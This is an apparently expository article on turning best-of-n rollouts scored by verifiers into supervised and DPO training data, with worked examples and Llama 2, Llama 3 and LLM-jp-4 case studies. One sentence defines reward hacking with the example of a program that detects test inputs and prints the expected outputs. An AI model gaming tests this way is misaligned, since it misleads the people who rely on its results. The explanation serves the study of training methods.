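# Building supervised and preference-training datasets from best-of-n samples ranked by a verifier

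## From sampled responses to training examples

Best-of-n data construction makes training data for a language model out of the model's own responses. A developer gives the model a prompt, samples several responses, scores each one, and uses the scores to choose which responses become training data. This is part of post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that has learned to continue text into an assistant, a problem solver or an agent. The method requires prompts and a way to score responses, but no human-written answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the simplest version, fine-tuning on the top-scoring responses, among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. In a well-known example, Meta used it in training the Llama 2 chat models.

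The policy is the language model that the developer samples from and then trains. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different text. A rollout is one complete sampled response, including any reasoning and tool calls. The sampling width, n, is the number of rollouts per prompt, and best-of-n means drawing n rollouts and keeping the one with the highest score. Lambert gives the usual range as 10 to 30 rollouts per prompt, or more.

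The verifier is whatever scores a rollout. For a math problem, it can be an answer checker, a program that compares the final answer with a stored one. For code, it can be a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Both usually return a pass or a fail. A policy's pass rate on a prompt is the share of its rollouts that pass.

Open-ended requests have no stored answer, so developers turn to learned scores. A judge is a language model prompted to grade responses. A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. It learns from comparisons in which someone preferred one response to another, and the standard fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preference:

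$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here r is the score, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response wins, and a gap of two points to 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change this probability, so a score of 1.4 has no meaning by itself.

### One prompt, eight rollouts

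For example, a prompt might ask how much 18 pens cost if a pack of three costs 2 euros. The answer is 12 euros, for six packs. A developer samples eight responses and runs both an answer checker and a reward model on them.

| Rollout | What the response does | Final answer | Checker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts six packs at 2 euros each | 12 | pass | 1.1 |
| 2 | Multiplies 18 by 3 and halves the result | 27 | fail | −0.4 |
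| 3 | Counts six packs at 2 euros, then checks the result | 12 | pass | 2.3 |
| 4 | Solves it correctly but spells the number out | twelve | fail | 0.9 |
| 5 | Charges 2 euros for every pen | 36 | fail | −1.6 |
| 6 | Finds six packs, then subtracts 6 from 18 | 12 | pass | 0.5 |
| 7 | Stops at the number of packs | 6 | fail | −0.9 |
| 8 | Repeats the error of rollout 2 in a long, tidy layout | 27 | fail | 1.4 |

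Three of the eight rollouts pass, so the observed pass rate is 0.375. Rollout 4 is a false negative, a good response that the verifier rejects. Rollout 6 is a false positive, a bad response that the verifier accepts. Its subtraction makes no sense and gives 12 by luck. The reward model scores rollout 8 above a correct solution. If the neat layout explains that score, the layout is a verifier artefact, a feature that raises the score without making the response better. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, as when a program detects the test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

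The simplest dataset keeps only the top-ranked response to each prompt. Rollout 3 has the highest reward model score, so the training example is the prompt with rollout 3 as the target text. If the developer ranks with the checker alone, three rollouts tie for first, and a second rule is needed to choose among them, such as picking one at random or taking the one with the highest reward model score.

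Another option is to keep every rollout that passes, here 1, 3 and 6. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes this form, in which all responses with the top reward go into the dataset. It wastes fewer samples but gives easy prompts a larger share of the data. With eight rollouts each, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 contributes about seven examples on average and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 contributes fewer than one, unless the developer sets a cap. Training on the top-scoring rollouts or on all the passing ones is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

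Lambert also describes selecting the K highest-scoring responses across the whole prompt set, regardless of prompt. In his example of five prompts with four responses each, the top five include two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best score is 0.6. Reward model scores are unreliable for this comparison because Bradley–Terry training compares responses to the same prompt, which does not establish whether 0.6 on one prompt is worse than 0.7 on another.

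A preference pair needs a loser as well as a winner. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, name two dominant ways of choosing it:

- Best-versus-worst takes the lowest-scoring rollout as the rejected response. The pair is rollout 3 over rollout 5, with a score gap of 3.9.
- Best-versus-random draws the rejected response uniformly from the remaining rollouts. Rollout 3 could meet any of the other seven, whose average score is 0.14, for an average gap of about 2.2.

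If the chosen and rejected texts are identical, the developer discards the pair. In this example, the random rule rejects a sound solution, rollout 1 or rollout 4, in two draws out of seven. A pass/fail checker allows a third construction, which chooses any passing rollout over any failing one and gives 3 × 5 = 15 possible pairs here. Three of those pairs reject the correct rollout 4, and five choose the lucky rollout 6.

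### The supervised loss

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the policy gives to the example responses. For one example the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, y is the selected response with |y| tokens, y_t is its t-th token and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it. π_θ is the policy, with θ its adjustable weights, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. An update that lifts the last probability to 0.5 brings the loss down to 1.61. The sum covers only the response, because developers mask the prompt's tokens so that the policy does not train on predicting its users' questions.

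The verifier's score does not appear in this formula. The sum gives equal weight to every token of every rollout in the dataset, so the incorrect subtraction in rollout 6 is weighted the same as the correct multiplication in rollout 1. Along with the right answers, the policy learns whatever else the selected rollouts have in common, such as particular phrasing or frequent use of tables.

The companion code to Lambert's book pairs each training run on reward-selected rollouts with a control run on randomly selected rollouts from the same pool. If training on the reward-selected rollouts works no better than training on the random ones, selecting by score gave no benefit on those prompts.

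### The preference loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs. It compares the policy with a reference model, π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy, usually from just before this training. For any response y to the prompt x, the log-ratio

$$d_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

records how far the policy has raised or lowered that response's probability since then. With chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

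$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(y_w) - d_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The positive number β controls how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference. With a larger β, a smaller shift in probability is enough to reduce the loss.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reached this loss from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a distribution q measured against p it is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. The best policy under that goal has a known form:

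$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. This leaves the probability of the observed preference in terms of the policy alone, and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A best-of-n pipeline may still use a reward model, but only to pick the pairs before training.

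Some invented numbers for rollout 3 over rollout 5, with β = 0.1, show how the loss moves.

| | Log-probability of rollout 3 (chosen) | Log-probability of rollout 5 (rejected) | β × change in gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42.0 | −38.0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After one possible update | −41.5 | −39.5 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| After another possible update | −43.0 | −41.0 | 0.2 | 0.598 |

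Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2 for every pair. In the first update, the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 0.5 and that of the rejected one falls by 1.5, so the difference between their log-ratios grows from 0 to 2.0. Under the policy, the wrong answer is still about 7 times as likely as the right one, down from about 55. The loss falls anyway because DPO measures only the change from the reference, regardless of how likely each response was at the start.

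The other update has the same loss even though it makes the chosen response less likely. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, with a larger drop for the rejected one, an effect known as preference displacement. The lost probability may shift to responses that aren't in the dataset.

Rafailov and colleagues also derive the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters. It raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrongly the policy currently orders the pair. In the example, this weight falls from 0.5 before the update to 0.45 after it, so a pair has less effect as the policy learns it. The weight does not depend on the gap between the verifier's scores, so a pair 3.9 points apart and a pair 0.1 points apart start training with equal weight.

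### More samples with a perfect verifier

Suppose the verifier makes no errors and each rollout passes independently with probability p. All n rollouts fail with probability (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one correct rollout, which is all that a supervised example needs, is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A correct-and-incorrect pair needs a mixed group, with at least one pass and at least one fail. That rules out the all-correct case too:

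$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

| Pass rate p | At least one correct: n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | Usable pair: n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 34.4% | 81.5% | 99.9% | 34.4% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 87.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 34.4% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
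| 0.99 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

With 16 samples per prompt, a hard prompt is almost as likely to yield a preference pair as a supervised example. A pair also requires a wrong answer, but 16 samples are almost never all correct when each has a chance p = 0.1 of being correct. Easy prompts almost always yield a supervised example but often lack the wrong answer needed for a pair. The number of samples needed to find a correct answer grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. A 95% chance of at least one correct answer takes 29 samples at p = 0.1, 299 at p = 0.01 and about 3,000 at p = 0.001.

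A larger n changes which prompts enter the dataset, but it does not improve the individual supervised examples. A passing rollout picked at random follows the policy's distribution restricted to correct responses, however many draws it took to find one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL divergence of this restricted distribution from the policy is log(1/p), where p is the policy's probability of a correct response. That is 2.3 nats at p = 0.1, regardless of n. Extra draws can waste computing time, but they add bad examples only if the verifier is imperfect. In that case, they give bad responses more chances to pass on the prompts where good ones are rare.

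### The distribution that best-of-n produces

With graded scores, n does change the selected response, and the effect has an exact form. Fix a prompt, and for any response y define two quantiles. F(y) is the probability that a fresh rollout scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y), the strict quantile, is the probability that it scores lower. The best of n rollouts scores no higher than y only if all n do, which has probability F(y)^n. It scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)^n. If no two distinct responses share a score, best-of-n selects y in exactly the cases that lie between these two events, so

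$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

At n = 1 this is the policy's probability of y. Suppose one response beats all others and the policy writes it 10% of the time. Then F = 1, F⁻ = 0.9, and best-of-16 selects it with probability 1 − 0.9^16, the same 81.5% as in the table above. A response from the middle of the ranking, with a probability of 1% and F = 0.5, becomes about 2,400 times rarer. Pukdee and colleagues give the corresponding probability that y is the rejected response in a best-versus-worst pair, (1−F⁻)^n − (1−F)^n.

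The formula also implies that best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the policy, because F and F⁻ lie between 0 and 1 and so F^n − (F⁻)^n is at most n(F − F⁻). With n = 16, a solution that the policy writes once in a million rollouts makes up at most 16 in a million of the winners.

Without ties, the highest-scoring of n rollouts beats a fresh rollout from the same policy with probability n/(n+1), or 94% at n = 16. If you draw n + 1 rollouts and set one aside at random, it is the best of them all with probability 1/(n+1), and otherwise the best of the other n wins. Ties lower the win rate, and Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n+1) is an upper bound. The verifier that picked the winner also judges these comparisons, so the win rate reflects real quality only as far as the verifier can be trusted. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time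 Alignment* (2026) shows that, among methods that only sample and score, best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor, though other methods can do better on expected reward.

The distance from the policy follows from the same quantiles. When repeated responses are rare, an ordinary rollout's quantile u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the winner's has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over winners, which equals log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, and the result is

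$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 this comes to 1.84 nats for the whole response, or less than 0.004 nats per token if the response has 500 tokens. Beirami and colleagues showed that the expression, which many papers had taken as exact, is only an upper bound, and a poor one when the rollouts repeat each other. If there are only two equally likely responses, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The bound is also poor for prompts with short factual answers, such as the capital of France. It is close for long reasoning, where two rollouts almost never match word for word.

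Win rate and KL divergence depend only on ranks. To say how much higher the winning score is, one needs the shape of the score distribution, and the customary stand-in is the normal curve. For n draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the expected maximum is

$$m_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

with φ the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution, a special case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). The integral has no simple closed form for general n. The maxima below up to n = 200 come from the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and the one for n = 400 from a curve that the same page fits to exact values. A University of Washington table agrees at n = 5, 8 and 16.

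| n | Win rate over a fresh rollout (at most) | KL divergence from the policy (at most, nats) | Expected maximum of n standard normal draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.81 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 97.0% | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |
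| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 99.5% | 4.30 | 2.75 |
| 400 | 99.8% | 4.99 | 2.97 |

Multiplying the last column by the standard deviation of a set of real scores and adding their mean gives the expected best score. The eight pen-problem scores have a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 1.29, which predicts a best score of 0.41 + 1.29 × 1.42 ≈ 2.25. The actual best was 2.3. By symmetry, the expected worst score is as far below the mean as the expected best is above it, so at n = 8 a best-versus-worst pair spans 2.85 standard deviations on average, and a best-versus-random pair spans 1.63.

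The gain from extra draws shrinks quickly. If scores are normally distributed, the first 16 draws put the expected best score 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, the next 84 add 0.74, and a further 100 add 0.24. The gain grows roughly as the square root of log n, and since the KL bound grows like log n, the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that earlier experiments found this square-root pattern and that later work proved it as an upper limit. Real scores are only roughly normal. With a judge that grades from 1 to 10, once a sample scores 10, more draws can only produce ties at the top.

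### Fixed datasets and online training

In the constructions so far, the developer samples, scores and selects rollouts before training, so the dataset is fixed and becomes outdated as the policy's weights change. Online reinforcement learning draws fresh rollouts from the current policy throughout training, and the verifier scores those. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, each prompt gets a group of rollouts, and each rollout gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the three passing pen solutions get +1.29 each and the five failures −0.77. The update uses all eight rollouts, making those with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every rollout passes or every one fails, all rewards equal the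 mean and the prompt provides no training signal, so the mixed-group formula applies here too. Lambert reports that many developers restrict online training to problems that the starting policy solves 20 to 80% of the time.

A compromise between the two is to repeat the cycle, resampling from the latest policy before each round of selection. Xiong and colleagues compared these repeated methods with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using four rollouts per prompt for rejection sampling and GRPO. Before training, the model averaged 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. Repeated DPO raised this to 48.8%, plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning to 52.3% and GRPO to 56.3%. A version of rejection sampling that corrects for rollouts coming from an older policy reached 56.1% while training only on correct responses. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but its outputs became less varied and GRPO overtook it.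 In ablations, most of GRPO's improvement over a plainer reinforcement-learning method came from ignoring prompts where every rollout was wrong.

That evidence comes from one task and two fairly small models, and Lambert reads the wider literature as showing that online methods keep a slight lead over DPO. Developers still train on fixed datasets because doing so is simpler, and because they can read through the data, search it for bad examples and filter it again before training starts.

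## How Llama 2, Llama 3 and LLM-jp-4 built their training data

Meta used best-of-n to fine-tune Llama 2 (2023) on the highest-scoring rollouts. It did the same for Llama 3 (2024), then ran DPO on pairs that people had ranked. LLM-jp, a Japanese project that develops its models in the open, built the preference pairs for LLM-jp-4 (2026) entirely from each model's own rollouts.

### Llama 2

Meta began with supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 annotated examples. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the resulting model's samples were often competitive with human-written answers, so Meta shifted its annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. Annotators made more than a million comparisons, which Meta used to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

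The helpfulness model ranked responses the same way as annotators in 63.2% of Meta's held-out helpfulness comparisons. The rate was 80.7% when annotators had called one response significantly better, and 54.7%, little better than chance, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

For each prompt, Llama 2's developers drew K rollouts (K is their term for the sampling width n) from the latest 70-billion-parameter chat model, scored them with their best reward model, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. They also trained the smaller Llama 2 chat models on the large model's highest-scoring rollouts, so that data came from a different model than the one being trained.

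Touvron and colleagues plotted the maximum and median reward among n rollouts, for n up to 100, averaged over the training prompts. The median, which represents a typical rollout, stays level as n grows, while the maximum keeps rising. They interpret the gap between the two as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best rollout. The real gain is probably smaller, because a fine-tuned policy doesn't reproduce its best rollout every time and the same reward model both selects the best rollout and scores it.

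Meta used the same plots to choose the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. The sampler divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 10% and 90%, a temperature of 1.25 raises the 10% to about 15%. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, Meta's label for this whole stage, including rejection sampling), the maximum reward among 10 to 100 samples was highest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. The best temperature had shifted during training, so Touvron and colleagues advise readjusting it as the model changes. It probably shifted because training on the best samples concentrates the model on fewer responses, and drawing more samples helps little if they are all alike.

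Meta trained five versions, V1 to V5. It used only rejection sampling until V4, and then added proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online reinforcement learning algorithm, on top. Up to V3, each version trained only on samples from the one before it. The models improved overall but lost some skills. For instance, V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems.

Touvron and colleagues do not say what caused the loss, but their set-up suggests an explanation. They trained each new version from the base model, so the selected samples were one of the main ways a skill could carry over from one round to the next. If V2 seldom rhymed, or the reward model gave rhyme little weight, few rhyming poems would reach V3's training data. In response, they added the top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds. They say this brought considerable improvements and solved the problem, but they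 give no figures, and they had found the loss by reading outputs rather than with a benchmark.

### Llama 3

Meta ran six rounds of post-training for Llama 3, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. It typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt from the latest chat model, or from a checkpoint strongest at a particular skill, and kept the one with the highest reward model score. The selected responses went into the supervised data along with other synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated material.

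Selecting examples by score left unwanted patterns in the data. In early rounds the developers found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, and they wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. They also scored the quality of each example twice, with the reward model and with Llama 3 as a judge. The two scores often differed, and keeping every example with a high score from either model recovered the most good examples on an internal test.

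Meta applied a stricter filter to Llama 3's coding data. Earlier versions of the model graded each response for correctness and style, and Meta kept only those that passed on both. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. Meta then revised responses to the hardest prompts until they passed. This restored the difficult material, but repeated attempts with the same judge also give a flawed answer more chances to pass.

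Llama 3's main preference pairs came from human annotators, not from these groups of 10 to 30 rollouts. Annotators compared responses from two different models and rated how strongly they preferred one on a four-level scale. Meta kept only the pairs in which the winner was "better" or "significantly better". Some annotators also edited the winning response, which gave a third text ranked above both. Meta trained the reward model on comparisons from every round but used mainly the latest batch for DPO, whose responses were closest to what the current policy would generate.

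Meta set β to 0.1 and made two changes to the DPO loss. It masked formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a turn, in both responses, because models trained without the masking had repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesized that this happened because the loss pushes the probability of a token that appears in both responses up in one and down in the other. It also added a likelihood term to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely during training.

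### Why DPO can make the chosen response less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) attribute preference displacement, which they call likelihood displacement, to similarity between the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses.

In a toy model of the mechanism, the policy's internal state is a single number h, and each answer's raw score changes with h at a fixed rate of +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The policy starts at 10% Yes, 85% No and 5% Never, and DPO trains it to prefer No over Never. DPO can widen the gap between those two scores only by raising h, which lowers the score of Never faster than the score of No.

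| | Yes | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 85% | 5% | 17 |
| After raising h by 1 | 46% | 53% | 1% | 46 |

The loss has gone down, and most of the lost probability has moved to the opposite answer. In a real model, the state and the rates are vectors. If w₊ and w₋ are the rate vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, a DPO step moves the state along w₊ − w₋, and the raw score of any token z changes in proportion to

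$$w_z \cdot (w_+ - w_-)$$

For the chosen token this equals ‖w₊‖² − w₊·w₋. The more similar the two tokens are, the less the chosen one gains, and some third token may gain more.

Razin and colleagues observed the same effect in real models. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt with "No" preferred over "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

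In a more realistic test, they sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ranked them with a judge that favored refusals. The model already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the data was meant only to teach refusal.

For whole responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The model computes an internal vector at each token position. If H₊ and H₋ are the sums of those vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

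$$\text{CHES} = H_+ \cdot H_- - \|H_+\|^2$$

Pairs with higher scores made the chosen responses lose more probability. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict how much they lost.

Apart from similarity, a chosen response can also become less likely if the policy already overrates it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a single training step and finds that a response becomes more likely when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the policy currently implies. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the drop also appears on test data. Researchers are still working on changes to the loss, as in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026).

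The likelihood term in Llama 3 follows Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They add the supervised loss on the chosen response, divided by its length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Meta set the weight α to 0.2. The two updates in the pen example had equal DPO loss, but the first raised the log-probability of the correct solution to −41.5 and the second lowered it to −43.0. If that solution has 60 tokens, the added term is 0.138 after the first update and 0.143 after the second. The total loss is therefore lower for the update that makes the correct solution more likely.

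Pang and colleagues tested the term on grade-school mathematics with Llama-2-70B-chat, using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. After one round, accuracy was 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it. The log-probability of the chosen solutions rose during training with the term and fell without it. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions before plain DPO did not help; accuracy was 60.3%.

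Choosing different pairs can work better than adding a likelihood term. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding the term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more.

### LLM-jp-4

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, of which about 4 billion are active for each token. Their post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with no online reinforcement learning. For the supervised stage, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote the reasoning and most of the answers, then graded them on five criteria. Only examples with full marks on all five stayed in. Best-of-n selection comes in at the DPO stage, with a separate dataset for each model:

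1. The developers draw four rollouts per prompt from the fine-tuned model, at temperature 1.0 and with top-p set to 0.95, which cuts off the least likely tokens.
2. gpt-oss-120b grades each rollout from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, or from 1 to 5 for safety on a set of safety prompts.
3. The highest-scoring rollout becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. If several tie, a random draw picks one winner and up to two losers.
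4. Three filters then remove unsuitable pairs.

With scores of 9, 9, 7 and 7, for example, one of the 9s can be paired with both 7s, giving two training examples.

Even if all four rollouts are poor, the best one would become the chosen response, and DPO would train the policy towards it. The developers therefore require the top score to be above 6 for helpfulness and above 3 for safety. A safety score of 3 means that a response is safe but useless or has other major faults, so this threshold should exclude refusals that offer no help.

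The top and bottom scores must differ by at least 2 points for helpfulness and 1 for safety. This is meant to remove near-ties, where grading noise may decide the winner. Such close comparisons can be unreliable, as the accuracy figures for Llama 2's reward model show. If scores are roughly normal, the best and worst of four rollouts are about 2.06 standard deviations apart on average, so a 2-point minimum discards many prompts whose standard deviation is below one point.

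The safety threshold allows a response scored 5 to be paired with one scored 4, even though both are safe, because a 4 means a safe response with minor faults unrelated to safety. Such pairs resemble the double refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Liu and colleagues mention no likelihood term, but they use β = 0.5, at which a pair reaches a given loss with a fifth of the shift needed at β = 0.1. Also, less than 1% of the pairs come from safety prompts.

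**Length ratio.** The developers drop a pair if one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. If the judge tends to prefer longer answers, unfiltered pairs would teach the policy to write longer answers. The filter limits this bias but doesn't remove it, because every chosen answer could still be 40% longer than the rejected one. The filter may also reduce likelihood displacement, because Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high CHES scores often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one.

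These steps left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. Some sources yielded far fewer pairs when the model reasoned at length. For the 8-billion-parameter model, one English mathematics set gave 5,000 pairs at low reasoning effort and 874 at high effort. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. With longer reasoning, all four answers may have been correct more often, leaving no clearly worse answer to form a pair, or a limit of 64,000 tokens per response may have removed some pairs.

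### Which choices the developers tested

Meta measured how temperature and the number of samples affected Llama 2's reward scores, but described the benefit of reusing samples from earlier rounds without reporting measurements. For Llama 3, it compared DPO with PPO and found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Benchmark results also fell when Meta applied the strict coding filter. Meta explained why it masked formatting tokens and added the likelihood term, but did not report results with and without these changes. The measured evidence for the likelihood term comes from Pang and colleagues.

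Liu and colleagues compared 16 controlled configurations to choose data for an earlier training stage, but report no such comparison for the choice of four rollouts, the score thresholds, the length limit or β. Their benchmarks cover the finished models, so they don't measure what any one filter contributed.

| Setting | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | LLM-jp-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per prompt | Not stated; plots cover 1 to 100 | Typically 10 to 30 | 4 |
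| Temperature | 1.2 to 1.3 found best after RLHF | Not stated | 1.0 |
| Verifier | Reward model | Reward model | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
| Use of the rollouts | Best one for supervised fine-tuning | Best one for supervised fine-tuning | Best and worst as a DPO pair |
| Source of DPO pairs | No DPO | Human comparisons of two models' responses | Judge's scores |
| Minimum top score | None stated | None stated | Above 6 (helpfulness), above 3 (safety) |
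| Minimum gap within a pair | No DPO | Winner rated at least "better" | 2 points (helpfulness), 1 point (safety) |
| Maximum length ratio | No DPO | None stated | 1.5 |
| β | No DPO | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weight of likelihood term | No DPO | 0.2 | None stated |

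## Mathematics and chemistry models trained on checked answers

An answer checker sorts rollouts into correct and incorrect ones with almost no computing. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains on the correct ones and discards the rest, even though they took just as much computing to generate. Preference pairs and online reinforcement learning use both kinds. Experiments in mathematics, chemistry and recommendation have compared these approaches, with mixed results.

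### Early methods that kept only correct answers

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on its own solutions to questions with known answers. The model wrote one solution per question. The researchers kept the solutions that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the new model to write the next set. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, accuracy reached 10.1%, compared with 5.8% for a model fine-tuned to give answers without any working.

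The model stops improving in this loop when it can't solve any of the remaining questions, because a failed question adds nothing to the dataset. For those questions, STaR puts the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, has the model write a solution that leads to it, and deletes the hint before training. This raised accuracy on a set of commonsense questions from 68.8% to 72.5%, but added only 0.6 percentage points on GSM8K. Sampling at a higher temperature instead made the models worse, because it produced more solutions that reached the correct answer through bad reasoning.

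Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, introduced the term rejection-sampling fine-tuning for a single round with many more samples. They drew 100 rollouts per GSM8K question, removed those with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, and kept one rollout for each distinct list of equations. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, but LLaMA-33B's barely changed (54.6% to 54.5%). Extra correct rollouts helped mainly when they solved the problem in a new way, and the larger model produced more correct rollouts per question (88.7 against 53.3) but fewer distinct ones (2.8 against 5.3). Pooling distinct solutions from several models raised the 7B model's accuracy to 49.3%.

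Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, combined repeated rounds with sampling at a temperature above zero. Their method, ReST-EM, retrains the base model in each round, and its gains shrank after a couple of rounds. They derived it from expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting models with hidden variables. Each round maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

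where π_old is the policy that wrote the rollouts and r is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for an incorrect one. The incorrect rollouts drop out because their weight is zero.

Giving them a negative weight changes less than one might expect. The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so the gradient of log π_θ averages to zero over fresh rollouts. A reward of +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail equals 2r − 1, and therefore

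$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2r-1)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

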